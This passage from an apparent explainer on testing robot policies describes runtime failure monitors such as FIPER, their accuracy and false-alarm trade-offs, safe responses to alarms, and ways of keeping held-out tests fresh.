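A run-time monitor might catch such a case. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents one called FIPER, which needs only a few successful trials and no examples of failure.

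1. **Score how unfamiliar the observation is.** The policy turns its latest observations into an embedding. Two further networks take this embedding as input. One has random weights that never change, and the other has learned to copy its output on successful trials. On familiar observations the two outputs nearly match. The distance between them is the score, and it tends to grow when the observation is new.
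2. **Score how uncertain the action is.** The policy generates a batch of possible action chunks from the same observation. For each future step, a program divides space into cells, counts how many of the planned gripper positions fall into each, and calculates the entropy. If 8 of 16 plans pass a vase on the left and 8 on the right, all within two cells, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 16 end up in different cells, it is 4 bits. Variance would be a worse measure, because it can be high even when the policy has two perfectly good plans.
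3. **Add up recent scores.** The program sums each score over a short window, so that one odd camera image doesn't set off an alarm.
4. **Set the thresholds.** In the simplest version, the program uses the same conformal method as RoboART, applied to the highest sum from each successful trial. With 50 trials and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest of these sums. A new successful trial under the same conditions then has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm.
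5. **Raise an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.**

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, using 50 successful trials for calibration, and on two real-world tasks, using 10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor flagged and the share of successes it did not flag.

| Task | Changed conditions | Test trials | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
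| Pushing blocks into boxes (simulated) | Block size, box position | 400 | 66% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | Block size, target position | 800 | 73% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | Size and shape of the object | 300 | 71% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | Position and twist of the rope | 20 | 85% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | Starting position of the chair | 20 | 96% |

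The average was 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. In failed trials, alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum trial length. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's window length and type of threshold based on its results on the same five tasks. The guarantee on false alarms also doesn't apply to the type they chose for FIPER, which sets a separate threshold for each moment of the trial.

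### Why unfamiliarity alone isn't enough

In the block-pushing task, the policy succeeded in 57% of trials with new block sizes and box positions, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every new condition would have been wrong in most of them. One earlier method, which checks only for unfamiliar observations, wrongly flagged 76% of successful trials across the five tasks.

Uncertain actions alone can also mislead, since a policy may hesitate briefly and then succeed. The results show how much difference it makes to require both signs:

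| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate for each moment | 92% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either score is high | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% |

Even at the rates in the first row, a robot that usually succeeds would trigger many false alarms. If the cup robot fails in 10% of 200 jobs, the monitor would catch about 18 of the 20 failures but also interrupt 63 of the 180 successes. Only 23% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate might be lower in an ordinary canteen, because most of FIPER's test trials took place in changed conditions.

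*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule and raises an alarm if either of two scores is high. One score measures how far the policy's internal features are from those of the training data, and the other measures how much each action chunk disagrees with the previous one. The first worked well for robots that kept retrying the same failed action, and the second for jerky movements. Requiring both scores to be high would have missed some of these failures. The either-or rule makes more sense where a missed failure could injure someone, and FIPER's rule makes more sense where false alarms would lead staff to switch the monitor off.

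### What a monitor can miss

FIPER could miss the shortcut in test E because the robot would reach smoothly and its embedding might resemble the training data. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, and they warn against relying on it alone around people.

The guarantees are also weakest on unfamiliar tasks, where they matter most. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that this kind of limit on false alarms assumes the calibration trials and the new trials are interchangeable, but that tasks the robot has never seen are not available for calibration. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect with a monitor that learns from examples of failure and sets targets for both false alarms and missed failures. On familiar tasks, the monitor met its false-alarm target every time it accepted one. On unseen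 tasks, it did so in only 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the target, although two standard ways of setting thresholds managed at most 21%. Their method also set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs because the data couldn't support the target, which is inconvenient but safer than setting one that doesn't work.

An alarm helps only if the robot can do something safe next. Stopping immediately can be dangerous. A robot that freezes with its gripper pressed into a table may keep pressing, and a humanoid that stops mid-step may fall over. If the cup robot lets go when it stops, it drops the cup. The safe response depends on what the robot is doing, so the team has to design several, such as backing away from a surface or lowering the cup before letting go. The tester should trigger false alarms at different points in the task to check that the interruption does no harm.

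Podolinsky and colleagues tried correcting the robot instead. In one example, their monitor raised an alarm before the gripper missed a toy mushroom. The system paused the policy, moved the arm towards the mushroom and resumed the policy. The robot then grasped the mushroom. The researchers showed this in a few examples but did not measure how often it works.

### Choosing between the responses

For the canteen, a limit on table height is the best immediate step, since the developer can apply it the same day and the height, which caused the failure, is easy to measure. Recording demonstrations on higher tables is worth the cost if many customers have such tables, and the team can raise the limit once the retrained robot passes new tests. If only one canteen has a higher table, raising the robot is probably cheaper.

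A monitor is a poor substitute for the height limit, because someone with a tape measure can identify a 95 cm table far more reliably than FIPER can predict a failure on it. A monitor is more useful for catching problems that nobody has listed, such as the reflection. Since it will miss some of these, the robot still needs a force limit, and the canteen should still give it plastic cups.

### Keeping the tests fresh

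If the team adds demonstrations at 95 cm, test B is no longer out of distribution in height. It is still a useful check after every update, but a pass no longer shows how the robot performs at a height missing from its training data.

A test can lose its value even if its conditions never enter the training data. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 65%, and gives each the same 20-trial test. The highest-scoring version will score about 81% on average, through luck alone. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the result will be about 16 points too high on average. To get a fair estimate, the team has to test the chosen version again in fresh trials, preferably in conditions that weren't used to choose it.

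A team can have fresh tests ready by holding back some conditions from the start. It might record no demonstrations between 80 and 85 cm or with green cups, and write this down so that nobody fills the gap by accident. Podolinsky and colleagues held out tasks from their monitor's training at three levels. The easiest was a new task that used a familiar skill, the next was a new combination of familiar parts, and the hardest was a whole skill, such as pushing a button, that was missing from the training tasks. A robot team could use the same levels to test its policy, since a good result on the first doesn't guarantee one on the third.

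Tests on held-back factors still cover only the variations the team thought of. A new site, such as a kitchen where nobody has recorded training data, brings differences that nobody chose. Once engineers have studied the failures there and collected data to fix them, they need another new site for the next test.

An outside tester can keep the conditions secret, but the developer needs some details to diagnose a failure. The tester could prepare two sets of similar conditions, share the videos from the first and keep the second to test the next version of the robot. The tester also has to make sure the robot doesn't upload its recordings during the secret trials, or the test could end up in the next set of training data.
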